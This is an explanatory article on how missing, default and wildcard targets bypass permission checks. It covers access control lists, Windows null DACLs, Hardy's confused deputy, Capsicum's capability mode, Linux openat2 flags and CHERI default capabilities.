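# Default and wildcard values as permission bypasses in capability-based access control

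## How a permission check handles a missing target

Access control determines which requests a computer system allows. When a program asks to read a file, spend from an account or delete a database, the system compares the request with a record of what the requester may do. That comparison needs a target, but sometimes the request doesn't name one, or the record has a blank or an asterisk in place of a name. The code must still return an answer. If it allows the request, it has treated the missing name as a permission, often a very broad one.

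### Subjects, objects and rights

Descriptions of access control use a small vocabulary. A subject is whatever makes the request, in practice nearly always a running program. An object is the thing that the request concerns, and a right is a kind of use, such as reading or writing. Butler Lampson set these out in 1971 as a table, the access matrix, with a row for each subject, a column for each object and the rights in the cells. Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, illustrate it with three users and three files:

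| | /etc/passwd | /u/markm/foo | /etc/motd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | read | write | nothing |
| Bob | read | nothing | read |
| Carol | read | write | read |

A system can store this table by column or by row. A column, stored with its file, is an access control list. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975), a tutorial, defines this as a list of the principals (users, or other parties accountable for what happens) who may have access to some object. The list for /etc/motd gives Bob and Carol read access, and the operating system checks it whenever a program asks for that file by name. A row, stored with its subject, is a list of capabilities. A program running for Carol holds three capabilities, one per file, and presents the relevant one when it requests access.

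The term "capability" comes from a 1966 operating system design in which every computation ran with a list of capabilities, each holding a pointer to an object and the actions allowed on it. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder called a capability "an unforgeable ticket" whose presentation proves that the presenter may have access to the object it names. Usage has drifted since. *SoK* (2026), a USENIX Security survey of capability operating systems, reports that the field lacks a consensus even on what capabilities are for, and it offers a definition and a set of characteristics for comparing designs. The older definitions already contain what matters for missing targets, which is that a capability is an unforgeable reference that both names an object and carries the right to use it in stated ways.

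File descriptors in Unix-like systems such as Linux work similarly. When a program opens a file, the system returns a small integer, called a file descriptor, and links it to the open file in a table that the program cannot access directly. A 2014 MIT OpenCourseWare lecture uses this table to explain what "unforgeable" means. A program can make up any integer, but if that slot in the table is null, the integer gives access to nothing. Miller and colleagues consider file descriptors nearly, but not fully, equivalent to capabilities, because an access control list governs the channel through which one program passes a descriptor to another.

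*A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (2026) describes access control lists as the widely adopted form of access control. It explains the continuing research on capabilities by their fit with least privilege, the rule that a program should run with only the rights it needs to do its job.

### A check that passes when nobody names a file

Suppose a folder holds 1,000 files and a user may delete only one of them, draft.txt. The service's delete operation takes an optional target, and its permission check refuses a request if a target is given and is not on the allowed list. Three requests show how this check works.

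| Request | Target given? | On the allowed list? | Result of the check | Files deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| delete draft.txt | yes | yes | pass | 1 |
| delete payroll.txt | yes | no | refuse | 0 |
| delete | no | does not arise | pass | 1,000 |

G means "a target is given" and L means "the target is on the list". The rule refuses a request when G ∧ ¬L holds, so it permits one whenever ¬G ∨ L holds. Its author almost certainly wanted to permit only G ∧ L. The two formulas differ only when no target is given, so a test suite can try all 1,000 file names without detecting the difference.

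The missing target does damage only when the delete code treats the blank as "no restriction". This is a common convention. A command that lists files, for example, lists them all when given no argument. The check treats the blank as "nothing here to compare", which is also reasonable, so two programmers can each make a defensible choice and together produce the result in the third row. If the check refuses a blank, or the delete code takes a blank to mean no files, the count in the last column drops to zero. A check that refuses a request when its input is missing or unexpected fails closed, and one that allows the request fails open.

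A variant is harder to spot in review. If a request carries a list of targets and the rule requires every target to be on the allowed list, an empty list satisfies the rule, because any statement about every member of an empty set is true. Here the check runs in full and passes. A null value (a value that stands for "nothing here", such as null, zero or an empty slot) can therefore cause a check to be skipped, as in the table, or satisfy it. Optional arguments create the same weakness in the tools that AI agents call.

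### Wildcards and implicit resolution

A request can name its target in full and still reach something nobody meant to approve. Suppose the administrator, to avoid listing files one at a time, adds draft* to the allowed list, a pattern that matches every name beginning with "draft". A week later a colleague creates draft-budget.txt, and the user deletes it. The check correctly allows the deletion because the name matches the pattern. The fault lies in the wildcard permission, which covers every target of a kind, including those created after the administrator wrote it.

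In implicit resolution, the system rather than the requester picks the target, either by using a default or by searching a list of places. For example, the list might again contain only draft.txt, while the delete code looks for a file of that name first in the current folder and then in a shared folder, taking the first one it finds. When the user asks to delete draft.txt, the check finds the name on the list, but the delete code can select a different draft.txt from the one the administrator had in mind.

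The problem is familiar from file paths. In *String processing errors*, a discussion among capability researchers, Karp (2026) opens with a permission that covers everything in the folder /data. The request supplies a path that begins with /data and then uses "..", the symbol for the folder above, to leave it. A check on the text accepts the path because of how it begins, and the operating system opens a file outside /data. Jonathan Shapiro, who co-wrote *Capability Myths Demolished*, replied that the problem is slightly worse, since /data may itself be a link to an arbitrary place, and the links can change before, during or after the lookup. On his account, even a perfect reading of the text would not determine which file the system will open.

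Null values, wildcards and implicit resolution should be kept apart because they need different fixes. Requiring a target fixes null values, but a wildcard in the permission still has to be narrowed. Neither change helps when a name leads to the wrong file. To prevent that, the system has to find the object first, check it, and then act on that same object without looking the name up again.

### Absent, empty and everything

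A careless design can use the same blank value for "no restriction" and "no permission", which are opposite instructions. Windows distinguishes them, but in a way that surprises people. Each protected object has a security descriptor, a record that can point to a discretionary access control list (DACL), whose entries allow or deny particular actions to particular users or groups. According to Microsoft's *Null DACLs and Empty DACLs*, if an object's DACL is null, Windows gives full access to any user who requests it, without normal security checking. If the DACL exists but has no entries, Windows gives nobody access.

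| State of the list | Who gets in |
|---|---|
| Absent (null) | everyone |
| Present, with no entries | nobody |
| Present, with an entry that allows Everyone full control | everyone |

Microsoft's *Null and Empty Discretionary Access Controls*, a blog post for administrators, explains the difference between empty and null lists by what is in memory. Windows has created an empty list, but it has no entries yet. When the list is null, there is no list in memory. The post compares the effect of a null list to full control for the Everyone group, and the top and bottom rows of the table do grant the same access. However, an auditor who searches the lists for "Everyone" will find the explicit entry in the bottom row but not the null list in the top row.

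The pseudocode in Microsoft's *Access Checks, part 2* tests early for a missing list and returns success if there isn't one. It then counts the entries and returns failure if there are none. It works through the list only after both tests. Microsoft's *Access Check Algorithm Pseudocode* describes this last step. The procedure starts with the set of rights that the requester wants and crosses off each one that an applicable entry allows. It refuses the whole request if an applicable entry denies a right still in the set, or if any right is left over at the end.

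That last stage fails closed, which makes the rule for empty lists nearly redundant. A pass over zero entries crosses off none of the requested rights, so the request would fail anyway. Full access for a null list, however, needed an explicit rule, placed before every step that would have denied the request. Microsoft's *Checking Object-Specific Access*, part of the specification for Active Directory (Microsoft's directory of users and machines), also puts the null-list rule before the empty-list rule.

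A null pointer in place of an access control list may mean that nobody asked Windows to protect the object, which is a case for allowing access, but it may also be the result of a faulty program. According to the blog post, the standard permission editor takes steps to prevent the null state, but other programs can easily produce it. Windows interprets the null pointer only when it checks access, not when a program saves the descriptor, so the mistake can remain until someone looks for it.

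### Fail-safe defaults and complete mediation

The null list goes against fail-safe defaults, one of the eight design principles in Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial. They credit E. Glaser with suggesting it in 1965. Under this principle, a protection scheme should deny access by default and identify the conditions that permit it. Saltzer and Schroeder argue that a mistake in such a scheme tends to cause a refusal, which users quickly report. If the scheme instead allows access unless a condition forbids it, a mistake tends to let somebody in, and in normal use nobody may notice.

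The delete example uses an excluding rule, which specifies when to refuse a request and allows everything else. The reverse rule would allow a request only if it gives a target that is on the list. It would therefore refuse a request with no target, even if the rule's author had never considered that case.

Complete mediation, another of the eight principles, requires a check of authority on every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder extend this to startup, recovery, shutdown and maintenance, and say designers should be sceptical of any scheme that saves time by remembering the result of an earlier check. The delete service checked one request and then made 1,000 accesses. If the same faulty rule ran inside the loop, once per file, it would allow draft.txt and refuse the other 999, because each file has a name by then, so G is true every time and the flaw in the rule has no effect.

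Saltzer and Schroeder offer the principles as warnings, not absolute rules, and it is easy to find a case that the two principles together do not cover. In the best-known case, the operating system did check the harmful access, against a permission that the administrators had granted on purpose.

### Hardy's compiler

Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes a case that he calls a nearly true story. About eleven years earlier, he was at Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers. Users could run a compiler, which translates source code into a form the machine can execute, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler was in a directory called SYSX. Its maintainers wanted statistics on which language features people used, so they had it write to (SYSX)STAT, a file in the same directory. To allow this, they gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write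 to any file in its own directory.

The company's billing records were also in SYSX, in a file called (SYSX)BILL. A user learned the name and supplied it as the destination for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system with a request to open the file for writing. The compiler's license allowed this, so the operating system opened the file, and the debugging output overwrote the billing information.

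The instructor in the MIT OpenCourseWare lecture translates the license into modern notation as /sysx/*, which makes the wildcard explicit. The compiler needed to write to only one file, but the license let it write to any file anyone put in the directory. Narrowing the license to (SYSX)STAT alone would have protected the bills, but a user could still have named (SYSX)STAT as the debugging file and overwritten the statistics. Hardy warns readers looking for other solutions that STAT needs protection too.

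The user's request was complete, but the compiler's request had no place to state whose authority the compiler was using. According to Hardy, the compiler ran with authority from two sources, the license and the user who had started it. It was supposed to use the license for statistics and the user's authority for debugging output, but it had no way to specify either. The operating system accepted any authority that would make the request succeed. The confused deputy of Hardy's title is a program that is led to use its own authority for a requester who lacks that authority.

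Miller and colleagues use the general term "ambient authority" for the condition that makes this possible. They define it as "authority that is exercised, but not selected, by its user." A program uses this kind of permission merely by running, without choosing or presenting it for each request. Their example is the Unix call that opens a file. The caller gives a name but no credentials, and the call succeeds or fails according to who the caller is. The MIT instructor adds the example of network firewalls, where a machine's requests succeed because it is inside the firewall, even if an outside website induced its browser to send them.

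Hardy considers several obvious ways the compiler could have checked the name, and rejects each. It could refuse any name in another directory, but users have good reasons to send output to other directories. It could refuse names in SYSX, but nobody had thought of the name SYSX when that code was written, and a person with legitimate access to SYSX might want output there. It could refuse only (SYSX)BILL, but then somebody would have to revise the compiler each time another sensitive file appeared. Hardy says the code that wrote the debugging file was correct at first and became wrong, though nobody had changed it, on the day the administrators added the license. The operating system's own rule for opening a file also kept growing, and it took fourteen boolean operators the last time he wrote it down.

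The students in the MIT lecture look for a solution using standard Unix tools but don't find a satisfactory one. They can split the program so that an unprivileged compiler calls a small privileged program to record statistics, but then anybody can call the small program and record anything. The compiler could instead repeat the operating system's permission check on the user's behalf, but the instructor objects that the copy may omit a case and will become outdated when the original changes.

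Tymshare's first fix was a system call that let a program "switch hats", or specify which of its two authorities it was using. If the compiler used the user's authority, its request to open (SYSX)BILL would fail, as it should. This addressed the diagnosed problem, but some programs soon turned out to need more than two authorities, and the call did not obviously extend to the system's other kinds of authority, besides file access.

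With capabilities, the compiler no longer has to choose whose authority to use. The administrators give it a capability to the statistics file, and the user gives it a capability to the file for debugging output. The compiler uses each for its own purpose. A user who may not write to the billing file has no capability for it to pass on, and knowing the name (SYSX)BILL doesn't help because the compiler no longer accepts file names. Hardy later built KeyKOS, a system based on this approach. He says that he and his colleagues had expected capabilities to take up a lot of storage, but that the systems were usually smaller than their list-based equivalents because capabilities replaced so many special-purpose mechanisms. This is his own report, not a measurement, and he had a product to promote.

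### Joining designation to authority

Miller and colleagues argue that capabilities differ from access control lists in the direction their references point. They use this difference to rebut what they call the Equivalence Myth, the idea that capabilities are unnecessary because rows and columns of the same matrix hold the same information. An access control list is stored with the file and refers to users, so users need a separate way to refer to the file, which in practice means a shared namespace. A capability is stored with the user and refers to the file, so it can both designate the object a request is about and authorise the request. With lists, designation and authorisation come from different sources, and the system has to match them. In Hardy's story, the user supplied the designation, the license supplied the authority, and the operating system combined them.

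From this they derive the property "no designation without authority", which means that anyone who can name an object to the system can, by that same act, use it. No system of access control lists can have this property. A system that has it also has no ambient authority, because every request must designate its object, and designating the object presents the right to use it. A system without ambient authority can still lack the property, which they illustrate with keys. Requiring a deputy to choose a labelled key for each door is better than having doors open by themselves for anyone authorized. But a deputy who tries every key on the ring at whatever door a stranger points out is as confused as Hardy's compiler. It helps if the stranger hands over the key with the request.

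If the only way to designate an object is to present a capability for it, a request that leaves out the target also leaves out the authority. This follows fairly directly from the argument for this property, though that argument does not discuss blank targets. The delete service would receive neither a target nor the authority to delete one, so no one has to remember to write a check for the empty case.

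This consequence holds only if the service does not substitute a capability of its own when the caller sends none. Such a fallback brings back implicit resolution, and with it the confused deputy problem. How a system treats an empty or default capability slot is therefore a design decision that affects security, in processors as well as operating systems.

People who have worked on capabilities for decades still disagree about how much to trust the deputy. In the discussion on paths, Karp holds that there is a vulnerability if somebody other than the deputy designates the resource, but not if the deputy does. Matt Rice answered that a single logic error could confuse a deputy that designates the resource itself. He would rather make the deputy unable to misbehave, with no channel through which the capability to the log could pass between the parties. This is more than Hardy's repair strictly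 needs. Rice's position looks stronger where the deputy's code is long or changes often, but Karp's is much easier to build.

### A capability can be too broad

Miller and colleagues concede that no security model can prevent people from writing bad programs. Combining designation with authority also does not limit how much a single capability covers. Hardy's repair works because the compiler gets a capability to the statistics file. If it instead got one to the directory SYSX and looked up the user's file names there, the billing records would be exposed again. Miller and colleagues also point out that the POSIX standard for Unix-like systems uses the name "capability" for the power to change the ownership of any file on the machine. They do not regard this as a capability in the proper sense, because the standard has a fixed set of such flags and none of them refers to a particular file.

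Some broad grants are intentional. In Karp's example, Alice means to give Bob everything in /data, including files she has yet to add, which a list of current files can't express. Karp proposes that the capability to /data should only let Bob ask for a capability to an item by name. Alice's machine keeps a map from names to capabilities. If Bob asks for foo.txt, he receives a capability to it. If he asks for a path that leads out of the folder, the map has no such entry. The grant therefore covers future files but nothing outside the folder. Shapiro's objection, which he also directed at capability systems, still applies, because whoever can change what a name refers to can change what Bob receives. Bob also still has access to all of /data. If the folder holds 1,000 files and Alice's capabilities allow deletion, Bob can designate each file correctly, present valid authority each time, and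 delete them all.

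## Capsicum: removing the default directory

In Karp's scheme for sharing /data, Alice's machine looks up a requested name in a map and either finds a capability or doesn't. A Unix-like system instead starts in some directory and follows the path one step at a time. Most requests don't specify the starting directory, so the system uses the current directory, a setting kept separately for each running program. Capsicum, a security framework from the University of Cambridge and Google, removes this default for any program that enters a confined mode.

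### From a file name to a file

Suppose a program asks to open draft.txt. The path doesn't begin with a slash, so it is relative, and the lookup starts in the current directory. If that is /data, the program gets /data/draft.txt. If a library inside the program has changed the current directory to /tmp, the same request opens /tmp/draft.txt. A process (a running program) inherits its current directory from the process that started it and can change it with the call chdir, according to CS50's *path resolution*, a copy of a Linux manual page.

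A path that begins with a slash, such as /data/draft.txt, is absolute. Its starting point is also a setting of the process, called the root directory. According to the manual page *path_resolution(7)*, this is usually the top of the whole file hierarchy, but a process can get a different one through the chroot call.

The kernel then looks up each part of the path in turn. The part ".." takes it to the parent folder, and a symbolic link, a file that stands for another path, takes it wherever that path leads. If reports is a link to /srv/old, the kernel resolves reports/../draft.txt to /srv/draft.txt, because ".." leads to the parent of /srv/old rather than back to the folder that contains reports. In the discussion that Karp started, Shapiro points out that Unix shells don't agree on such cases, because some simplify the text of the path first and others look up each part in turn.

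| Step of the lookup | What determines where it leads | Who chose that |
|---|---|---|
| Start of a relative path | current directory | the parent process, or whatever code last called chdir |
| Start of an absolute path | root directory of the process | the parent process, or an earlier call to chroot |
| Ordinary name | the folder's entry for that name | whoever last changed the entry |
| ".." | the folder's place in the tree | whoever last moved the folder |
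| Symbolic link | the path stored in the link | whoever created the link |

The kernel uses the process's permissions at every step, checking whether the process may search each folder on the way and open the file at the end. Whoever created the link chooses where the request goes, but their permissions are not used, and the process may not know about the link.

A newer call, openat, takes a file descriptor for an open directory as an argument and resolves relative paths from that directory. *OPEN(2)*, a manual page from FreeBSD, the Unix-like system for which Capsicum was first planned, describes two ways around this argument. If the program passes the constant AT_FDCWD instead of a descriptor, the kernel uses the current directory, as it does for the older call open. If the path is absolute, the kernel ignores the argument.

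### Capability mode

*Capsicum* (Watson, Anderson and colleagues, 2010) addresses programs such as web browsers, which process untrusted pages and images while running with all of their user's permissions. It lets a program split itself into parts and give up authority in the risky ones. A part gives up authority by calling cap_enter, which sets a flag on its process. Any process it starts later inherits the flag, and nothing can clear it.

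In capability mode, the kernel denies access to global namespaces, which are sets of names that processes anywhere on the machine can use. Watson and colleagues list eleven in FreeBSD, including file paths, process numbers, network addresses and shared memory names. Like a file name, a process number identifies something without granting any right to it, so Capsicum adds a file descriptor that refers to a process and lets its holder manage that process.

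In capability mode, Capsicum denies access to each system setting, including any that FreeBSD adds later, until a developer marks it as available. In 2010, the developers marked about 30 of 3,000 settings. FreeBSD's *CAPSICUM(4)* manual page, dated January 2026, gives the figure as about 60 of more than 15,000.

A confined process can use file descriptors it already holds or that other processes pass to it. Ordinary descriptors were too powerful. For example, even a read-only descriptor lets a program change a file's permission settings. Capsicum therefore lets a program restrict a descriptor to rights chosen from a set of about 60. A program can make a weaker descriptor from a stronger one (attenuation), but it can't add rights back.

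The kernel checks these rights in the one function that turns a descriptor's number into a reference to the open file. Watson and colleagues added an argument to that function for the rights an operation needs. The compiler reports every call that omits this argument and the build fails, so a programmer can't skip the check by forgetting the argument.

Directory descriptors can also be limited, and a confined process can still use one to open files by name beneath that directory. In the 2010 paper's example, descriptor 4 refers to the directory /lib. A request to open libc.so.7 relative to descriptor 4 succeeds, while requests for ../etc/passwd and /etc/passwd fail. A web server could similarly give a worker process a descriptor for one site's directory. The worker could then open any file there without asking a more privileged process each time.

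Some system calls make the kernel open a path that isn't in their arguments, so a filter on those arguments would miss it. For example, one Unix call runs a program from a file descriptor rather than a path, but the program's file contains the path of a helper that loads its libraries, and the kernel opens that path itself. Watson and colleagues put their restriction in the kernel function that handles all path lookups, so it also covers this case.

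Capsicum makes more work for programmers, who have to find out what each part of a program needs and pass it in. Adapting tcpdump, a network monitoring tool with a history of security flaws, took about ten lines of code, and adapting Google's Chromium browser took about 100. Capsicum's library closes every descriptor that the programmer does not explicitly pass on, which is another fail-safe default.

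### The same request before and after

FreeBSD's source code includes tests for openat that make the same requests before and after the process calls cap_enter. The limited descriptor in these tests carries the right to look up names.

| Request | Before, with an ordinary descriptor for /etc | Before, with a limited descriptor for /etc | After cap_enter, with either descriptor |
|---|---|---|---|
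| passwd | opens | opens | opens |
| ../etc/passwd | opens | refused | refused |
| /etc/passwd | opens | opens | refused |
| /etc/passwd, with AT_FDCWD in place of a descriptor | opens | does not apply | refused |

Before a program calls cap_enter, a limited descriptor blocks the step to the parent directory, but the absolute path still opens the file because the kernel ignores the descriptor. Watson and colleagues' 2010 paper, however, describes absolute paths as refused whenever a program passes a capability. A comment at the top of the test file repeats that rule, but the tests further down expect the absolute path to work. Limiting a descriptor is therefore not enough to confine a program that still has its ambient authority, since the program can use the absolute path instead.

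The test with AT_FDCWD also uses an absolute path, so it does not isolate the effect of the default, but other tests in the file do. Their setup code successfully opens the current directory through AT_FDCWD. Once the process is in capability mode, a request for topfile, which is in the current directory, fails if it relies on AT_FDCWD and succeeds if the program passes a descriptor for that directory. According to FreeBSD, the kernel returns a different error code for AT_FDCWD than for a path that leaves the directory, so a programmer can tell the two failures apart.

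The tests also cover symbolic links. Every link works with an ordinary descriptor before the program calls cap_enter. With a limited descriptor or in capability mode, the kernel follows only links that stay inside the directory. It refuses a link that leaves the directory and comes back in, even though the program is allowed to open the final file. Any file that a program opens through a limited directory descriptor inherits that descriptor's limits on rights.

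### Parent steps and moving folders

The first version of Capsicum allowed programs to use ".." to move to a parent directory from anywhere except the delegated directory itself, as Watson and Anderson explain in *Connecting the Dot-Dots*. This seems sufficient, because a lookup that begins inside a directory should have to pass through that directory to get out. The rule was also easy to implement, and programs could keep using ".." and renaming files as before.

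The argument depends on folders staying where they are during a lookup, but the kernel doesn't perform a lookup as one indivisible operation. In the case Watson and Anderson found, two cooperating threads use writable descriptors for two directories, one inside the other. While the first thread's lookup is in a subfolder of the inner directory, the second thread moves that subfolder to the outer one. The lookup's remaining parent steps then start from the new location, so they never reach the inner directory, where the kernel would have refused them, and they can end in a folder that neither descriptor covers. The confinement fails without the rule being broken, because the lookup never takes a parent step from its starting directory.

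Ordinary testing can easily miss such a flaw because it depends on the exact order of two operations. Watson and Anderson used the model checker SPIN, which takes a simplified description of a system and explores every order in which its steps can happen. In the model, banning ".." in any path that starts from a directory capability closed the flaw, as did some narrower restrictions. They mention that removing the call that renames files, or preventing simultaneous changes to the directory tree, would also be enough. These results apply to the kernel only if its code matches the model.

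Watson and colleagues chose to ban ".." entirely. Their 2010 paper describes the alternatives, preventing only certain renames or adding more coordination between lookups, as riskier. The ban broke existing software such as the Apache web server, which turns on a module with a link that begins with ".." and points from one configuration folder to its neighbour. Watson and Anderson also found nearly identical flaws in at least one other sandboxing product.

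FreeBSD later relaxed the rule. The manual text in FreeBSD's *svn commit* (2016) excludes every path containing "..", but the current manual excludes only paths where ".." leads outside the starting directory. Administrators can restore the full ban with a system setting.

### Limits on a single lookup

Linux has a similar restriction that applies to one request at a time. Its call openat2, which dates from Linux 5.6, takes a directory, a path and a set of flags that limit the lookup. The Linux manual page *openat2(2)* describes these among them:

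| Flag | Effect |
|---|---|
| RESOLVE_BENEATH | refuses any step outside the starting directory, including absolute paths |
| RESOLVE_IN_ROOT | treats the starting directory as the root, so /etc/passwd means etc/passwd inside it |
| RESOLVE_NO_SYMLINKS | refuses all symbolic links |
| RESOLVE_NO_MAGICLINKS | refuses special system links, some of which can lead out of a container |
| RESOLVE_NO_XDEV | refuses to cross into another mounted file system |

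RESOLVE_BENEATH permits ".." in a path as long as the lookup stays inside the starting directory. If the kernel can't rule out an escape, perhaps because someone moved a directory during the lookup, it fails closed by returning an error, and the program can try again.

The Linux developers modelled the flag on FreeBSD's earlier O_BENEATH but fixed a flaw in it. O_BENEATH let a path leave the starting directory as long as it ended back inside. According to a FreeBSD bug report, a confined program could use this to learn which user names exist without opening any forbidden files, because a path that goes out through a user's home folder and back fails if that folder doesn't exist. FreeBSD 13 replaced O_BENEATH with a flag equivalent to the Linux one.

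In openat2, a zero in the field for lookup flags means no restriction, so a programmer who forgets RESOLVE_BENEATH gets an ordinary lookup with the full authority of the process. The call also still accepts AT_FDCWD. However, it returns an error if the kernel doesn't recognise a flag, whereas the older openat ignores unknown flags. A program that requests a restriction an old kernel lacks will therefore not get an unrestricted lookup by accident.

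Vinícius dos Santos Oliveira recommended this kind of lookup, relative to a descriptor for /data, as an answer to Karp's problem. It suits a trusted program that handles other people's paths and must also open its own files. The drawback is that a program that opens files in 200 places must set the flag correctly wherever an untrusted path can arrive, including inside libraries. A single call to cap_enter covers all 200, but the program then also loses ordinary access to its own files.

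### When the process supplies the default

Many Unix programs call open with a plain file name, which always fails in capability mode. A FreeBSD developer has written a proof of concept that would make these programs work by allowing relative and absolute paths in capability mode. The process or one of its ancestors must first give the kernel a descriptor for the directory where each kind of path starts. Calling cap_enter clears both descriptors, so a process can't carry its old directories into confinement unnoticed. The main purpose is to run a program in capability mode from its first instruction, without having to trust it to confine itself.

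Redox, a Unix-like system written in Rust, has gone in a similar direction. NLnet's *Capability-based security for Redox*, the funder's project page, describes a plan, begun in June 2025, to replace internal file descriptors with Capsicum-style capabilities. Omatsu presented the work in *Capability Based Security in Redox* at the 2026 FOSDEM conference. Redox now holds the current directory as a file descriptor. In a passage that appears in OSnews' *Capability-based security for Redox*, Omatsu says the change simplified the kernel by moving namespace management out of it. He describes the sandboxing this allows mostly as future work.

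The FreeBSD proposal's developer believes it leaves Capsicum's security model unchanged, since the process must still provide the directory descriptors and only how it passes them differs. This looks right as far as confinement goes, because a request that omits the directory can reach only what the process could have reached by including it.

The process can still use the wrong one of its own permissions. Take an image converter with a descriptor for its settings folder and another for a customer's folder. If the settings folder is the default and the customer asks for output in a file called config, a plain open call may overwrite the settings, much as Hardy's compiler overwrote the bills. With openat, the programmer must pass one of the two descriptors, and a reviewer can see which. The default is also a single setting for the whole process, so a library can change it between two requests,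 and an ancestor process may have chosen it before the program started. A supplied default is therefore reasonably safe for a program that works for one party with one folder, but much less safe for a deputy.

The kernel must also limit where a lookup can go from the supplied directory. FreeBSD's jails confine groups of processes to separate parts of the file tree. FreeBSD's security advisory *Jail chroot escape via fd exchange with a different jail* (2026) describes how cooperating processes in two jails could exchange directory descriptors through a shared folder. At each step of a lookup, the kernel checked whether the lookup had reached the root directory of the process's own jail. A lookup that began in the other jail's part of the tree never reached that root, so it could continue upward and gain access to the whole file system. As with Capsicum's moving folders, the lookup did not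 cross the boundary that the kernel checked. FreeBSD has corrected the kernel, but administrators must still prevent unprivileged users outside a jail from passing directory descriptors into it.

### The dispute over names

The participants in Karp's discussion in April and May 2026 disagreed about how much of this machinery to keep. Douglas Crockford blamed "..", which extends access from a folder to its parent and the folders above that, and wanted to abolish it. Rice wanted to abolish the current directory as well, because it is a hidden setting that can change. He also recalled that directories in KeyKOS and its successors have no root and no built-in parent, so an entry called ".." exists there only if somebody adds one.

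Richard Gibson questioned whether Karp's map adds anything. He argued that code refusing a capability for ../etc/passwd must interpret ".." as correctly as code refusing the file. Karp replied that a service can either construct a designation or select one, a distinction he credits to Niki Aimable Niyikiza, whose post on path checks had prompted the discussion. A service that constructs a designation by joining /data to the requester's text may produce one outside the folder. If it selects from existing entries instead, ../etc/passwd is just a string that matches none of them.

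Karp's answer holds if the map alone interprets the name. Niyikiza adds this condition and warns that the guarantee weakens on ordinary Unix systems, where other software may interpret names outside Alice's control. Capsicum falls on the "constructs" side of this distinction because the kernel still resolves a path that the requester wrote, so it needs rules for parent steps, links and folders that move.

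Selection doesn't resolve Shapiro's objection that names can be rebound in capability systems too. He argues that rebinding can cause almost any problem that exploiting ambient authority can. If Bob keeps the capability he received for foo.txt on Monday, he can keep using that file whatever happens to the name, but if he looks the name up again on Tuesday, he may not get the same file.

Rice wants a deputy that can't misbehave, and he thinks Hardy's solution provides one. A KeyKOS factory is a trusted service that creates programs and controls which capabilities reach them. In Rice's account, the factory starts the compiler without a capability to the log and gives it only a narrow way to send data there. His main argument is that it is easy to prove that a program can't confuse permissions it doesn't have, and much harder to prove that its path checks cover every case. The factory also has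 to be written correctly only once, while every team that writes a deputy has to get its own path checks right.

Karp disputes this reading. He says the compiler must be able to write to the log while it works for Alice, or nobody could bill her. If its own code then picks the wrong file, he calls that "a bug, not a vulnerability". The distinction matters for blame, but the owner's file is overwritten either way.

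Rice has another objection, which applies to Capsicum's directory descriptors as much as to Karp's map. Suppose Alice shares /data with Bob and Carol, and months later saves a file there for Bob alone. Carol gets access to it too. Karp's answer is to use a separate folder for each person. Rice doubts that ordinary users will keep doing this, and would prefer new files to stay private until someone explicitly shares them.

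They also disagreed about what to call the permission for /data. Karp reserved "capability" for a reference to a single resource, and called a grant of everything in /data a delegation, from which Bob can obtain capabilities. Under that definition, he maintained, a properly built capability system can't have confused deputies, though he admitted that his first one broke the rule. Mark Miller, who co-wrote *Capability Myths Demolished*, replied that objects that provide other objects are common, and that a capability can designate one of these like any other object. In his experience, potential confused deputies do occur in capability systems, but far less often and with clear warning signs. He pointed to maps keyed by an object's identity, which can let a program combine two references into more authority than either gives alone. Rice took this as support for his doubts about shared maps,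 and thought a map that only one party uses was much less risky.

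## CHERI and seL4: default and null capabilities

Capsicum removes the default directory from a confined program, but the program still reaches its own memory through plain numeric addresses. On an ordinary processor, an instruction that reads memory supplies an address such as 4100, and the processor allows the read if the running program as a whole may use that address. CHERI (Capability Hardware Enhanced RISC Instructions), a processor design, attaches the permission to the address. Old programs supply only the number, so a CHERI processor can check it against a default permission instead. The protection then depends on what that default allows.

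### A pointer with limits

A pointer is the value a program uses to refer to a place in memory. On a 64-bit CHERI processor, pointers are capabilities, which take up 128 bits instead of 64. *CHERI capabilities*, from the CTSRD-CHERI research project that developed the design, describes a capability as an address, compressed metadata and a one-bit tag. The metadata includes bounds, which limit the capability to a range of memory, and permissions such as read and write. The tag shows whether the capability is valid and is stored outside the memory that programs can address.

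RISC-V International's draft CHERI specification doesn't let software set the tag directly. If a program tries to widen a capability's bounds or add a permission, the operation fails or the result has a zero tag. Writing ordinary data over any byte of a stored capability also clears its tag. Programs can therefore weaken capabilities but not strengthen them, and every valid capability derives from a root capability present when the machine started.

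Before reading n bytes at address A, the processor checks that the capability has its tag set and grants read permission, and that base ≤ A and A + n ≤ top, where top is the first address past the end of the capability's range. If any check fails, the processor raises an exception instead of reading.

In C, a null pointer points to nothing. CHERI represents it as an all-zero capability with a zero tag, according to CTSRD-CHERI's *Capability representation in memory*. But the zeros in the bounds don't always encode an empty range. The table compares null capabilities in RISC-V's 64-bit format and in the format for CHERIoT, a version of CHERI for small devices. It also includes the "infinite" capability, which permits everything.

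| Capability | Tag | Permissions | Bits that encode the bounds | Memory within the bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Null, 64-bit format | 0 | none | all zero | all of it |
| Infinite, 64-bit format | 1 | all | all zero | all of it |
| Null, CHERIoT format | 0 | none | all zero | none |

In the 64-bit format, a null capability has the same bounds as a capability for the whole address space, and is distinguished from it by its tag and permissions. The instruction for reading the upper bound ignores the tag, so a service that used it to check the size of a caller's buffer could mistake a null capability for an enormous buffer. The processor would still block the service's first attempt to use that capability.

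### One read under four authorities

Older code runs in what the specification calls address mode, where an instruction's register supplies only an address. The processor checks that address against the default data capability, held in a separate register called ddc. The program doesn't name ddc, so the authority ddc gives it over memory is ambient. Address mode is a deliberate exception to the specification's principle of intentional use, under which software with many privileges should name the one it is using.

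Suppose a program has a 64-byte buffer that starts at address 4096, so top is 4160. The program's secret key is at 5000, and another component's data is at 9000. The program tries to read one byte.

| What authorises the read | Byte 4100, in the buffer | Byte 5000, the key | Byte 9000, another component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit capability for the buffer | succeeds | fails | fails |
| Default that covers all memory | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |
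| Default that covers 4096 to 8191 | succeeds | succeeds | fails |
| Null default | fails | fails | fails |

The null default has a tag of zero, so it stops even the legitimate read. The narrowed default keeps the program out of the other component's data, but a mistake in handling the buffer can still expose the key. Putting the buffer's capability in the register makes no difference, because address mode takes the address from it and ignores the bounds.

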